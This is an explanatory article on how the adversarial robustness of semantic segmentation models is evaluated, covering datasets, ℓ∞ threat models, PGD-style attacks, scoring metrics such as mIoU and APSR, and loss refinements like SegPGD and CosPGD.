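# How the adversarial robustness of image segmentation models is evaluated

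## Segmentation models, adversarial perturbations and the two forms of attack

Semantic segmentation assigns one of K classes to every pixel of an image. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation model returns a map of the same size that labels each pixel, for example as road, car or person. Researchers most often cite self-driving cars and medical imaging as applications, and a wrong map can do harm in both. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the model's output wrong and usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first studied these perturbations on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and began to attack segmentation models around 2017. Most of the methods now in use date from between then and 2024, though new attacks are still appearing in 2026.

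To evaluate a segmentation model's robustness, testers attack it and score the maps it produces. The score depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the model. Several segmentation models seemed robust until someone tested them with stronger attacks, so readers need to know which attack produced a robustness score and how that attack works.

### The task and its datasets

A segmentation model computes K numbers for each pixel, one per class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of a pixel into probabilities,

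$$p_r = \frac{e^{u_r}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{u_k}},$$

and the model assigns the pixel to the class with the highest value (the argmax). If the logits for road, pavement and car are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the pixel becomes road. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so to change the label an attacker has to lift some other class above the true one. Once a wrong class leads, a wider lead changes nothing in the map.

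Most published tests use one or more of three datasets. Pascal VOC grew out of a yearly competition that ended in 2012. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, its organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describe photographs from Flickr with twenty object classes, such as aeroplane and sofa, and a background class for everything else. They exclude a thin border around each object from the scoring. *Understanding Convolution for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) gives the split of the 2012 edition and describes training on patches of 512 × 512 pixels, padded with zeros.

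Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) present Cityscapes in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded street scenes from a moving car, mostly in German cities, and finely labelled 5,000 images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They defined 30 classes but score only the 19 that are common enough. ADE20K has the widest vocabulary, with 3,169 distinct labels. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) describe how a single annotator labelled everything in scenes of many kinds. They built their benchmark from the 150 classes that cover the most pixels.

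| Dataset | Classes scored | Training / validation / test images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2012 | 20 and background | 1,464 / 1,449 / 1,456 | varies; 512 × 512 is a common training patch |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 2,975 / 500 / 1,525 | 2048 × 1024 |
| ADE20K | 150 | 20,210 / 2,000 / 3,000 | varies; large images rescaled to a shorter side of 512 |

The organisers of Pascal VOC and Cityscapes do not publish the test labels, and attack papers generally use the validation images. Scores from different datasets are hard to compare even without an attack. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) reports results for one architecture trained by the same method on Pascal VOC and ADE20K. On clean images, it classified 92.7% of pixels correctly on Pascal VOC and 70.5% on ADE20K. ADE20K's larger number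 of classes probably explains much of the gap, and inconsistent labelling may explain some. When the ADE20K annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, only 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before, whereas two Cityscapes annotators agreed on 96%.

### What the attacker may change

The threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may alter. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Few real attackers would know this much, but the aim is to measure robustness in the worst case.

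The rules also limit the size of the perturbation δ. The customary measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change made to any single colour value of the image,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|,$$

and the budget ε is the largest ℓ∞ norm that the attack may use. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack papers rescale these values to the interval from 0 to 1, so that one step of the file becomes 1/255. At ε = 8/255 a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range. The attacker may shift the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once, each in its own direction. The perturbed image must still be an image, and so a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

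Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, use a budget of 8/255 and call it general practice. Croce and colleagues go up to 12/255 for robust models and start at 0.25/255 for an ordinary one, which a perturbation below 1/255 can already ruin. Rounding an image back to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a step (0.5/255). Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, acknowledge that neither their attack nor the ones they compare it with produces valid 8-bit images. Results at such small budgets are therefore evidence about the function the network computes, but they do not show whether the perturbed picture would still fool the model after being saved as a normal file.

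Other threat models exist. A patch attack changes only one region of the image, with no tight limit on how much the pixels there can change. A universal attack uses a single perturbation meant to work on many images. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model output a particular wrong map. Croce and colleagues, for example, use "grass" or "sky" as the target for a whole scene and completely alter an ordinary model's output at 2/255.

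The standard test is ℓ∞-bounded and untargeted, so any wrong class counts as damage. Rony and colleagues object that untargeted attacks can produce segmentation maps so unrealistic that a simple check would reject them. This objection is fair if the test is meant to represent real sabotage, but weaker if the aim is to measure how many pixels can be misclassified.

### From one gradient step to many

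A gradient-based attack needs a loss L, a differentiable function that increases as the prediction gets worse. A simple choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class, averaged over the pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then computes the gradient of L with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry $g_i$ for each colour value in the image, which is the rate at which L changes as that value increases.

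The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers, uses this gradient once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here x is the image and y is the map of true labels. The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the loss is roughly linear close to x, so L(x + δ) is about L(x) plus the sum of all $g_i \delta_i$. When no $|\delta_i|$ may exceed ε, that sum is largest if every $\delta_i$ equals ε times the sign of $g_i$. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of all $|g_i|$. An image has hundreds of thousands or millions of colour values, so a very small change to each can add up to a large effect.

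The loss is seldom linear over the full distance ε, so FGSM's single step in the initial direction can miss much better perturbations. Rony and colleagues call FGSM's robustness estimates rough and say that early studies that relied on FGSM and an iterative version of it largely overestimated the robustness of segmentation models.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh before each. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, write the update as

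$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the budget. Despite the name, the attack moves up the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm the projection is only a clipping operation: any colour value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and implementations also clip to the range from 0 to 1. Take the red value of 120 again, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Four steps in the same direction bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, because the rest of the image has changed in the meantime, the value starts to come down again. FGSM has no such chance to correct itself. The tester still has to choose α and the number of steps; a later version, APGD, sets its own step size from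 the progress of the loss.

### Two ways of posing the problem

PGD belongs to the fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a given ε. Croce and colleagues state the task as

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^{D},$$

where a runs over the pixels, f(x + δ)ₐ stands for the K logits of pixel a, and D is the number of colour values. A minimal-perturbation attack turns the problem round. It fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

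$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{share of wrong pixels} \ge \nu, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^{D}.$$

Rony and colleagues begin with a stricter criterion, which requires every pixel to be wrong. They then relax it to ν = 99% of the labelled pixels, reasoning that a few correct pixels do little to make a segmentation map usable, and acknowledge that any particular threshold is arbitrary.

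Both forms of attack depend on the number of wrong pixels, which gradient methods cannot optimise directly. This number stays constant under very small changes to the image and jumps when a pixel switches class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A fixed-budget attack therefore maximises a proxy loss, a differentiable function that replaces the error metric. A minimal-perturbation attack needs a similar substitute for its condition on wrong pixels, for instance one based on the gap between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit.

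A fixed-budget attack gives a score at one ε, and testers repeat it at several budgets to see how fast the model deteriorates. A minimal-perturbation attack gives a distance for each image, which testers summarise as a median or plot as a curve. This distance does not show how much damage a smaller perturbation could do. If an image needs a perturbation of 9/255 before 99% of its pixels are wrong, an attack at 8/255 might still make 90% of them wrong, or almost none.

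### Why segmentation is the harder target

An attack on a classifier has to change one decision per image, whereas an attack on a segmentation model has to change many decisions with a single perturbation. Croce and colleagues put the number at 10⁵ or more, and Rony and colleagues put it at more than 2 million for a full Cityscapes image.

An attacker can adjust three colour values at each of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image. But the logits of a pixel depend on a wide area around it, so each colour value influences the decisions at many pixels. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels' losses. If a higher red value at some point would increase the loss at 600 pixels and decrease it at 400, the update can still move that value in only one direction, and it may push some pixels back towards their correct class. Which pixels dominate the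 sum depends on the loss function, whereas in image classification the attack has only one decision to change.

Some attacks on classifiers do not carry over to segmentation models. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, searches for one penalty weight to balance the size of the perturbation against a single misclassification condition, and Rony and colleagues note that this search cannot handle a condition for every pixel. Attacking segmentation models also takes a lot of memory and time. They report that one gradient computation for a large network on a full Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB of memory, and that a run of 500 iterations over the 500 validation images takes about a day with the largest model they attacked.

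A perturbation that fools a segmentation model can exist even when it is hard to find. Rony and colleagues found perturbations with an average norm below 1/255 that made 99% of the labelled pixels wrong on every ordinarily trained Cityscapes model that they tested. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early work had created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are safer than classifiers.

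### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Let A(δ) be the share of pixels that a model classifies correctly on the image x + δ. Robustness is the minimum of A(δ) over all perturbations within the budget. An attack cannot search all of them, and the one it returns may give a higher A(δ) than the minimum. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case score. Similarly, in the minimal-perturbation form, the norm that an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient norm.

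A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, and anyone can check this by running the model on the perturbed image and counting the wrong pixels. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been poor. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, and a researcher who tests a proposed defence carelessly will get a better figure than one who tests it well.

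Matyasko and colleagues show how much the choice of loss can matter in a comparison on one adversarially trained Pascal VOC model at 12/255. Their attack left 53.1% of the pixels correct with plain cross-entropy as the loss and 30.7% with their own loss, using the same optimiser and 300 iterations in both cases. Croce and colleagues had earlier reduced the figure for this model to 28.1% by combining several attacks, and the true minimum may be lower.

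### Adversarial training

The main defence in these tests is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed images computed against its current weights. Halmosi and colleagues write it as one problem inside another,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights and the expectation runs over the training data. For each batch an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the images that the attack produced. The weights have now changed, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. With k attack steps, training costs k + 1 times as much as usual, and this tempts people to keep k small. The inner maximum is subject to the same reservation as any other attack result, since a few steps of PGD may fall well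 short of it. Halmosi and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as a heuristic, though a reliable one: it offers no guarantee, and only an attack on the finished model can show how much robustness it has produced.

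## How the damage is scored

After an attack on a test set, the tester summarizes the predicted maps, one for each perturbed image, as a few percentages. Papers on segmentation attacks mostly use four scores: pixel accuracy, the attack pixel success rate, and two versions of mean intersection over union. These scores can differ widely for the same maps because they weight small objects and rare classes differently.

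### Counting pixels

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted class is correct. If $y_a$ is the true class of pixel a, $\hat{y}_a$ the predicted class, and M the set of pixels that the tester scores, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{a \in M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_a = y_a].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. Rony and colleagues count the wrong pixels instead and call the result the attack pixel success rate (APSR):

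$$\text{APSR} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{a \in M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_a \neq y_a].$$

APSR is one minus accuracy when both are computed over the same pixels. Testers usually report accuracy as an average over the test set, whereas they compute APSR for each image. Rony and colleagues apply their 99% threshold to this per-image score. In a targeted attack, APSR is instead the share of pixels that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

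Every pixel counts the same in both scores, so large regions dominate them. According to Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, the Pascal VOC organisers addressed this in 2007 by computing accuracy for each class separately and averaging over the classes. But this average doesn't count false positives, so a model could label a wide margin around every bird as bird with little loss in score. In 2008 the organisers switched to intersection over union, which most segmentation benchmarks have used since.

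### Intersection over union

Take the class bird. True positives (TP) are bird pixels that the model labels as bird, false positives (FP) are other pixels that it labels as bird, and false negatives (FN) are bird pixels that it labels as something else. Intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

the overlap of the true and predicted regions divided by the area that they cover together. To get one figure for a test set, the tester has to average over K classes and N images, and the order matters. Class-wise mIoU first adds up the pixels of each class over all the images:

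$$\text{class-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{n} TP_{nc}}{\sum_{n} \left(TP_{nc} + FP_{nc} + FN_{nc}\right)}.$$

This is the usual mIoU. Because it exists only for the test set as a whole, an attack on a single image can aim at it only indirectly, through a bound that splits into one term per image. Image-wise mIoU computes a score within each image first:

$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|C_n|} \sum_{c \in C_n} \frac{TP_{nc}}{TP_{nc} + FP_{nc} + FN_{nc}}.$$

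$C_n$ is the set of classes that count in image n, and papers can differ on what belongs in it. Most photographs show only a few of the K classes. If a class appears in neither the true map nor the prediction, its IoU is 0/0. If the model predicts a sofa in a picture without one, the sofa's IoU is 0. Wang and colleagues leave out every class that is missing from the true map, even if the model predicts it. The falsely predicted sofa then lowers the score only by reducing the IoU of the classes whose pixels it covers. For tasks with just one foreground class, they instead give a score of 0 when the model predicts that class in an image without it. Halmosi and colleagues write the image-wise formula as a plain sum over all K classes, which doesn't specify how to treat missing classes.

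Image-wise mIoU also gives extra weight to classes that occur in many images. Wang and colleagues therefore propose another version, which averages each class's IoU over the images that contain that class, then averages the results across classes. Attack papers rarely report this version.

### Two birds

Suppose a test set consists of two images of 10,000 pixels each. One shows a bird of 4,000 pixels, the other shows a bird of 100 pixels, and everything else is background. Under attack, the model still labels 90% of the large bird's pixels correctly, but it labels the rest of that bird and all of the small one as background. It labels all the actual background pixels correctly.

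| Score | Large bird's image | Small bird's image | Both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96% | 99% | 97.5% |
| APSR | 4% | 1% | 2.5% on average |
| Bird IoU | 90% | 0% | 87.8% pooled, 45% averaged |

Suppose an attack on two images, each containing one bird, leaves 500 of their 20,000 pixels misclassified, for an accuracy of 97.5%. In the first image, 400 pixels are wrong and the bird's IoU is 3,600/4,000, or 90%. In the second, 100 pixels are wrong, but they make up the whole bird, so its IoU is 0%. Pooling the two birds gives an IoU of 3,600/4,100, or 87.8%, while averaging their separate IoUs gives 45%. Accuracy and APSR depend only on the share of pixels that are wrong, so both rate the second image as less damaged, even though its only object has vanished.

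Including the background narrows the gap between class-wise and image-wise mIoU, which become 92.4% and 70.7%. The background's IoU is 6,000/6,400 in the first image and 9,900/10,000 in the second, because the lost bird pixels count as false positives for background. The second image still scores 49.5% because the background counts for half of its average.

### A size bias in robust models

Halmosi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in models that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially. They attacked each Pascal VOC validation image with ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. The table gives their figures for two of these models, named tiny and small for their network size, and for a PSPNet, an older architecture, that Halmosi and colleagues trained adversarially themselves. Each cell lists the percentage on clean images first, then the percentage under attack.

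| Score | Tiny | Small | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 / 71.84 | 93.10 / 70.57 | 79.12 / 46.15 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 / 32.79 | 73.53 / 32.66 | 23.27 / 5.88 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 / 13.20 | 75.11 / 12.89 | 36.10 / 13.31 |
| Pixel accuracy without background | 86.39 / 52.99 | 88.53 / 55.50 | 38.46 / 9.06 |
| Class-wise mIoU without background | 79.68 / 43.14 | 81.76 / 43.76 | 23.59 / 4.98 |
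| Image-wise mIoU without background | 42.29 / 7.31 | 43.48 / 7.51 | 13.55 / 3.59 |

On clean images, class-wise and image-wise mIoU nearly agree for the tiny and small models. Under attack, both models keep about 33% class-wise but about 13% image-wise. The tiny model under attack scores more than five times as high as PSPNet when mIoU is averaged by class, but the two are level when it is averaged by image.

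Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the models of Croce and colleagues have learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. They point to the predicted maps and show an example with two bird photographs. Under attack, the small birds disappear completely from the maps, while much of the large bird remains, especially in the tiny model's map.

The explanation is plausible, but it probably does not account for the whole gap between 33% and 13%. Part of the gap may come from how classes absent from the image are scored. Without background pixels, an image with a single kind of object has an IoU equal to the share of the object that the model labels correctly. On clean images the tiny model labels 86% of all object pixels correctly, yet its image-wise mIoU without background is only 42%. Poor results on small objects could explain some of this, but the average would be hard to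 get that low unless absent classes were counted as zeros. The predicted map for an attacked image often contains several such classes, and they would lower the image-wise score even if all objects were the same size.

Scoring each object separately would be a more direct check. Wang and colleagues describe how to do this for datasets that outline every object individually. In an image of several birds, each true positive or false negative pixel is assigned to the bird it falls on, and the pixels wrongly labelled "bird" are divided among the birds in proportion to their size. They found that the resulting scores are usually very close to those from their image-by-image average for each class, so that average could serve as a substitute on Pascal VOC.

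PSPNet shows the opposite pattern and scores higher on image-wise mIoU than on class-wise mIoU. Its accuracy under attack is 46% with the background counted and 9% without it, so most of what it still gets right is background. The background is one of 21 classes in class-wise mIoU, but one of only two in the image-wise score for an image with one kind of object. A model that gets little besides the background right therefore scores higher image-wise. This means image-wise mIoU can't safely replace class-wise mIoU, and Halmosi and colleagues report both.

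Researchers may still report only class-wise mIoU because doing so does little harm on clean images. When Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks and tested them on 12 datasets without any attack, the ranking of the networks changed only slightly from one kind of mIoU to another. On the Pascal Context dataset, however, all 15 networks scored 0% on the worst 1% of images for each class, even though their averages over all images were between 46% and 60%. Some of the zeros in an attacked test set may therefore predate the attack. Halmosi and colleagues plot the distributions of single-image scores for clean and perturbed images side by side, which shows how many of the zeros are new.

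### Rare classes and small objects

Rony and colleagues call mIoU "biased towards small regions" and use APSR instead. Halmosi and colleagues raise a seemingly opposite objection, that the usual mIoU is insensitive to errors on small objects. Both are correct criticisms of class-wise mIoU.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imbalance in segmentation datasets. Class imbalance means that some classes cover far more pixels than others, and size imbalance means that some objects are far larger than others. In one of their street scenes from Cityscapes, the side mirror of a nearby car takes up about 2,000 pixels, while a whole car in another scene takes up about 1,000.

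Class-wise mIoU weights every class equally, however few pixels it has. In the Pascal VOC validation set, background covers 74% of the pixels, which leaves an average of 1.3% for each of the 20 object classes. Misclassifying one pixel of an average object class therefore lowers the score roughly 57 times as much as misclassifying one background pixel. This bias matters to Rony and colleagues because they want to know how many pixels the attack causes the model to misclassify, "irrespective of the original class".

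Class-wise mIoU makes no such correction within a class. All bird pixels in the test set go into the same sums, so a bird of 100 pixels has a fortieth of the weight of a bird of 4,000. Halmosi and colleagues object to this imbalance between large and small objects. Class-wise mIoU can thus overweight birds as a class, compared with background, while underweighting small birds within that class. Switching to APSR removes the extra weight on the class but leaves small objects with as little influence as before. An attack can even reach an APSR of 99% while the bird is still segmented perfectly, if the bird covers no more than 1% of the image.

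The choice of score matters little when an attack makes nearly every pixel wrong. On one ordinary Cityscapes model, the perturbations that Rony and colleagues found, all below 0.55/255, brought mIoU down to 2.1%. Halmosi and colleagues report 0.00% for ordinarily trained models at 8/255, by accuracy and by both kinds of mIoU. The scores diverge for models that still label part of the image correctly under attack, including most of the models claimed to be robust.

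### Background and void pixels

A model that labelled every pixel of Pascal VOC as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74%. Its class-wise mIoU would be only about 3.5%, because the background class would score 74% and the other twenty classes would score zero. Pixel accuracy on this dataset therefore needs a second figure, such as accuracy on object pixels alone. The tiny model under attack has an overall pixel accuracy of 72% and an accuracy of 53% on object pixels.

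Researchers commonly leave the background out of both training and scoring. Croce and colleagues argue against this for robustness tests because an attacker can disturb any part of the image, and a model that marks a person on an empty road has failed even if the road counts as background. So they train and test with background as its own class, which makes 21 classes on Pascal VOC and 151 on ADE20K.

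Excluding background pixels from the score can hide false positives, because objects that the model wrongly predicts in the background are no longer counted. When Halmosi and colleagues excluded the background, the tiny model's class-wise mIoU under attack rose from 32.79% to 43.14%, although its accuracy fell.

M excludes void pixels, such as the object borders in Pascal VOC and the unscored classes in Cityscapes, because predictions there can't be judged right or wrong. An attacker may still change the colours of these pixels, which can affect the predictions at labelled pixels nearby.

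Attacks also need a rule for background and void pixels, since the loss can include or ignore them. In the supplement to their paper, Halmosi and colleagues report ignoring the background on every dataset when they ran minimal-perturbation attacks. For fixed-budget attacks, they ignored only the void class of Cityscapes and treated the Pascal VOC background as an ordinary class. They took these rules from earlier work to keep their results comparable with it, so the attacks in their evaluation do not all target the same pixels.

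### Resizing, cropping and tiling

Before the attack, the tester has to resize the images to fit the model and the available memory. The budget then applies to the colour values of the resized image. Resizing can affect both the clean score and the attack.

Rony and colleagues attack Cityscapes images at full size, while Halmosi and colleagues halve both sides, leaving a quarter of the pixels. On Pascal VOC, Halmosi and colleagues scaled the longer side of each image to 512 pixels according to their main text, but the shorter side according to their supplement. A 500 × 375 photograph becomes 512 × 384 under the first rule and 683 × 512 under the second, which gives nearly 80% more pixels. According to Halmosi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues resize the Pascal VOC images to 512 × 512, crop them to the central 473 × 473 and attack only the crop, which discards about 15% of the resized image.

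Testers of segmentation models often resize the image before the model segments it, then resize the resulting map to the image's original size before comparing it with the labels. Rony and colleagues omit both resizing steps and report only marginal differences in the usual scores.

Splitting images into tiles changes the evaluation more. Two earlier groups whose training methods Halmosi and colleagues examine cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles one by one, and averaged the predictions where tiles overlapped. Averaging improves the predicted map because correct predictions in one tile can offset errors in another, and an attack on a single tile does not account for this. A pixel in an overlap can also receive a different perturbation in each tile, in which case the score may not correspond to any single perturbed image.

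The same two groups also ran the model on a mirrored copy of each clean image and averaged the two maps. According to Halmosi and colleagues, this raises the clean scores considerably. The groups did not do this for the attacked images, so part of the reported difference between clean and attacked scores came from the mirroring.

Halmosi and colleagues had to read the published code to find some of these details, because the papers omit them. They could reproduce the published values with the original procedures, but their own procedure gave different values, even without an attack. For what appears to be the same tiny model, Croce and colleagues report a clean class-wise mIoU of 75.2%, while Halmosi and colleagues measured 72.09%. Under attack at 8/255, the figures are 34.6% and 32.79%. A difference of this size between papers is not evidence that one attack is stronger than the other.

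## Why plain cross-entropy makes a weak attack, and the first repairs

Early attacks on segmentation models maximised cross-entropy, which keeps rising as the probability of a pixel's true class falls, even after the pixel is misclassified. An attack can therefore increase the loss for many iterations while hardly changing the predicted map.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a pixel's true class. The cross-entropy at that pixel is −ln p, which has no upper limit. If a pixel is already misclassified with p = 0.01, lowering p to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6 without making the label any more wrong. At a correctly classified pixel, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.8, yet it changes the label if one other class receives all the remaining probability. The useless change at the first pixel therefore adds more to the total loss than flipping the labels of five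 pixels like the second.

### Misclassified pixels dominate the gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so the size of each pixel's gradient matters more than the loss itself. Write $u_{ak}$ for the logit of class k at pixel a, and $p_{ak}$ for the probability that softmax makes of it. The gradient with respect to the image x is then

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_{ak} - \mathbb{1}[k = y_a]\big)\, \nabla_x u_{ak}.$$

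The bracket is the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to one logit. The K brackets of a pixel act as its weight in the sum. Their squares add up to

$$\|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 = (1-p)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2.$$

The probabilities of the K − 1 wrong classes sum to 1 − p. Their squares have the smallest sum when all of them are equal, namely (1 − p)²/(K − 1). Since no probability exceeds 1, the squares also cannot add up to more than 1 − p. Croce and colleagues combine these two facts into the bounds

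$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p) + (1-p)^2.$$

Both bounds rise as p falls. With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, the squared norm lies between about 1.03 and 1.97 at p = 0.01, and between 0.011 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. The upper bound is loose for confident pixels because the squares of the wrong classes' probabilities sum to at most (1 − p)², which lowers the maximum at p = 0.9 to 0.02. In terms of the norm itself, a pixel at p = 0.01 has 7 to 14 times the weight of one at p = 0.9.

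Cross-entropy gives more weight to pixels that the model gets wrong. This is useful in training, because those are the pixels where the model needs to improve. An attack maximises the same loss, so it focuses mostly on pixels that are already misclassified. This isn't a problem when attacking an image classifier, because the attack has succeeded once the image's single label is wrong.

The argument leaves out the factor $\nabla_x u_{ak}$, which measures how strongly the image affects each logit and can differ from pixel to pixel. Measurements still agree with the argument. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet and found that misclassified pixels supplied most of it. Plain PGD also needed many iterations. On Cityscapes, another adversarially trained PSPNet had a class-wise mIoU of 28.79% after 10 iterations, 9.29% after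 40 and 3.95% after 100, so stopping at 10 would have overstated its robustness.

### Houdini, an early proxy loss

Researchers worked on the mismatch between loss and score before they traced it to individual pixels. *Houdini* (Cissé, Adi and colleagues, 2017) proposes a proxy loss for structured prediction, meaning tasks whose output has many connected parts, such as a segmentation map or a transcript. It multiplies the task loss, which is the error the tester cares about, by a probability that approaches 1 as the network's score for its wrong output grows without limit. The product approaches the task loss but never exceeds it. Unlike cross-entropy, it therefore cannot keep growing once the attack has done all the damage the task loss can measure.

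*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this consistency with the evaluation criterion as Houdini's main appeal. The benefit for PGD is limited, however. The task loss has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it enters Houdini's gradient only as a multiplier. A single multiplier for the whole image leaves every sign in the gradient unchanged, and PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the signs. A loss can redirect the attack only if it changes the weights of pixels relative to one another.

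### SegPGD separates correct from wrong pixels

Gu and colleagues do this by splitting the cross-entropy into two sums. With N pixels, of which the set $P^T$ is currently correct and the set $P^F$ currently wrong, SegPGD maximises

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{a \in P^T} L_a + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{a \in P^F} L_a, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where t is the current iteration and T the total number. In a run of 100 iterations, λ is 0 in the first, so only correct pixels count. It reaches 0.25 at iteration 51 and 0.495 at the last, when the two sums have almost equal weight and the loss is nearly plain cross-entropy again.

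Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), a 2017 attack, essentially sets λ to 0 throughout, so it ignores pixels that are already wrong. According to Gu and colleagues, this works poorly because the ignored pixels can become correct again within a few iterations. They see a similar problem with any fixed λ below one half, because once most pixels are wrong, the low weight no longer keeps them all wrong. Their schedule therefore focuses on the correct pixels early and on keeping pixels wrong later. In their ablation, the linear schedule lowered mIoU more than fixed values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and more than equal weights. They also describe logarithmic and exponential schedules, which worked about as well.

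The main experiment covers PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. For each dataset, each architecture was trained once on clean images and once adversarially with three-step PGD. Gu and colleagues ran PGD and SegPGD on the eight resulting models at 8/255 with a step size of 0.01, for up to 100 iterations. SegPGD reached a lower mIoU than PGD for the same number of iterations. Single-step SegPGD, in which λ is always 0, was also stronger than FGSM.

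The theoretical case for SegPGD is weaker. The SegPGD paper argues, in what it calls a convergence analysis, that the attack's first step makes the model misclassify more pixels than PGD's does, assuming that pixels misclassified from the start stay misclassified under small perturbations. For later steps, the paper points to the weights but does not prove that the advantage persists.

### CosPGD replaces the split with a smooth weight

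Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to SegPGD's hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. When a pixel's prediction changes from correct to wrong in the first iterations, its weight drops from almost 1 to almost 0, and it jumps back if the prediction becomes correct again. A pixel that is only just classified correctly gets the same weight as one the model is certain about. The schedule also removes the effect of SegPGD's weighting by the end of the run.

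CosPGD multiplies the cross-entropy of each pixel by a cosine similarity:

$$L = \sum_a \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(u_a),\, e_{y_a}\big)\, L_a, \qquad \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(u_a),\, e_{y_a}\big) = \frac{p}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}.$$

The two vectors are the model's current probabilities at the pixel and the one-hot vector $e_{y_a}$, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Matyasko and colleagues instead describe the weight as the similarity between the original and adversarial outputs. That would be a different attack, because a pixel that the model misclassified from the start would keep a high weight as long as its prediction stayed the same.

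The table compares the weights in a simplified case where all the probability that the true class loses goes to one other class, and the attack treats the cosine as a constant within each step. Each cell gives the length of a pixel's weighted logit gradient, with SegPGD running for 100 iterations.

| p of the true class | Label | Plain cross-entropy | SegPGD, iteration 1 | SegPGD, iteration 51 | CosPGD |
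|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | wrong | 1.40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 0.99 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | correct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | correct | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | correct | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |

SegPGD's correction weakens quickly. From about iteration 20, a pixel whose true class has probability p = 0.01 again has more influence than one at p = 0.9. CosPGD gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels throughout the run, but still gives weight to those near the decision boundary, which are the most likely to flip back. Neither attack gives much influence to pixels at p = 0.999, because their cross-entropy gradient is close to zero and a weight of at most 1 cannot enlarge it.

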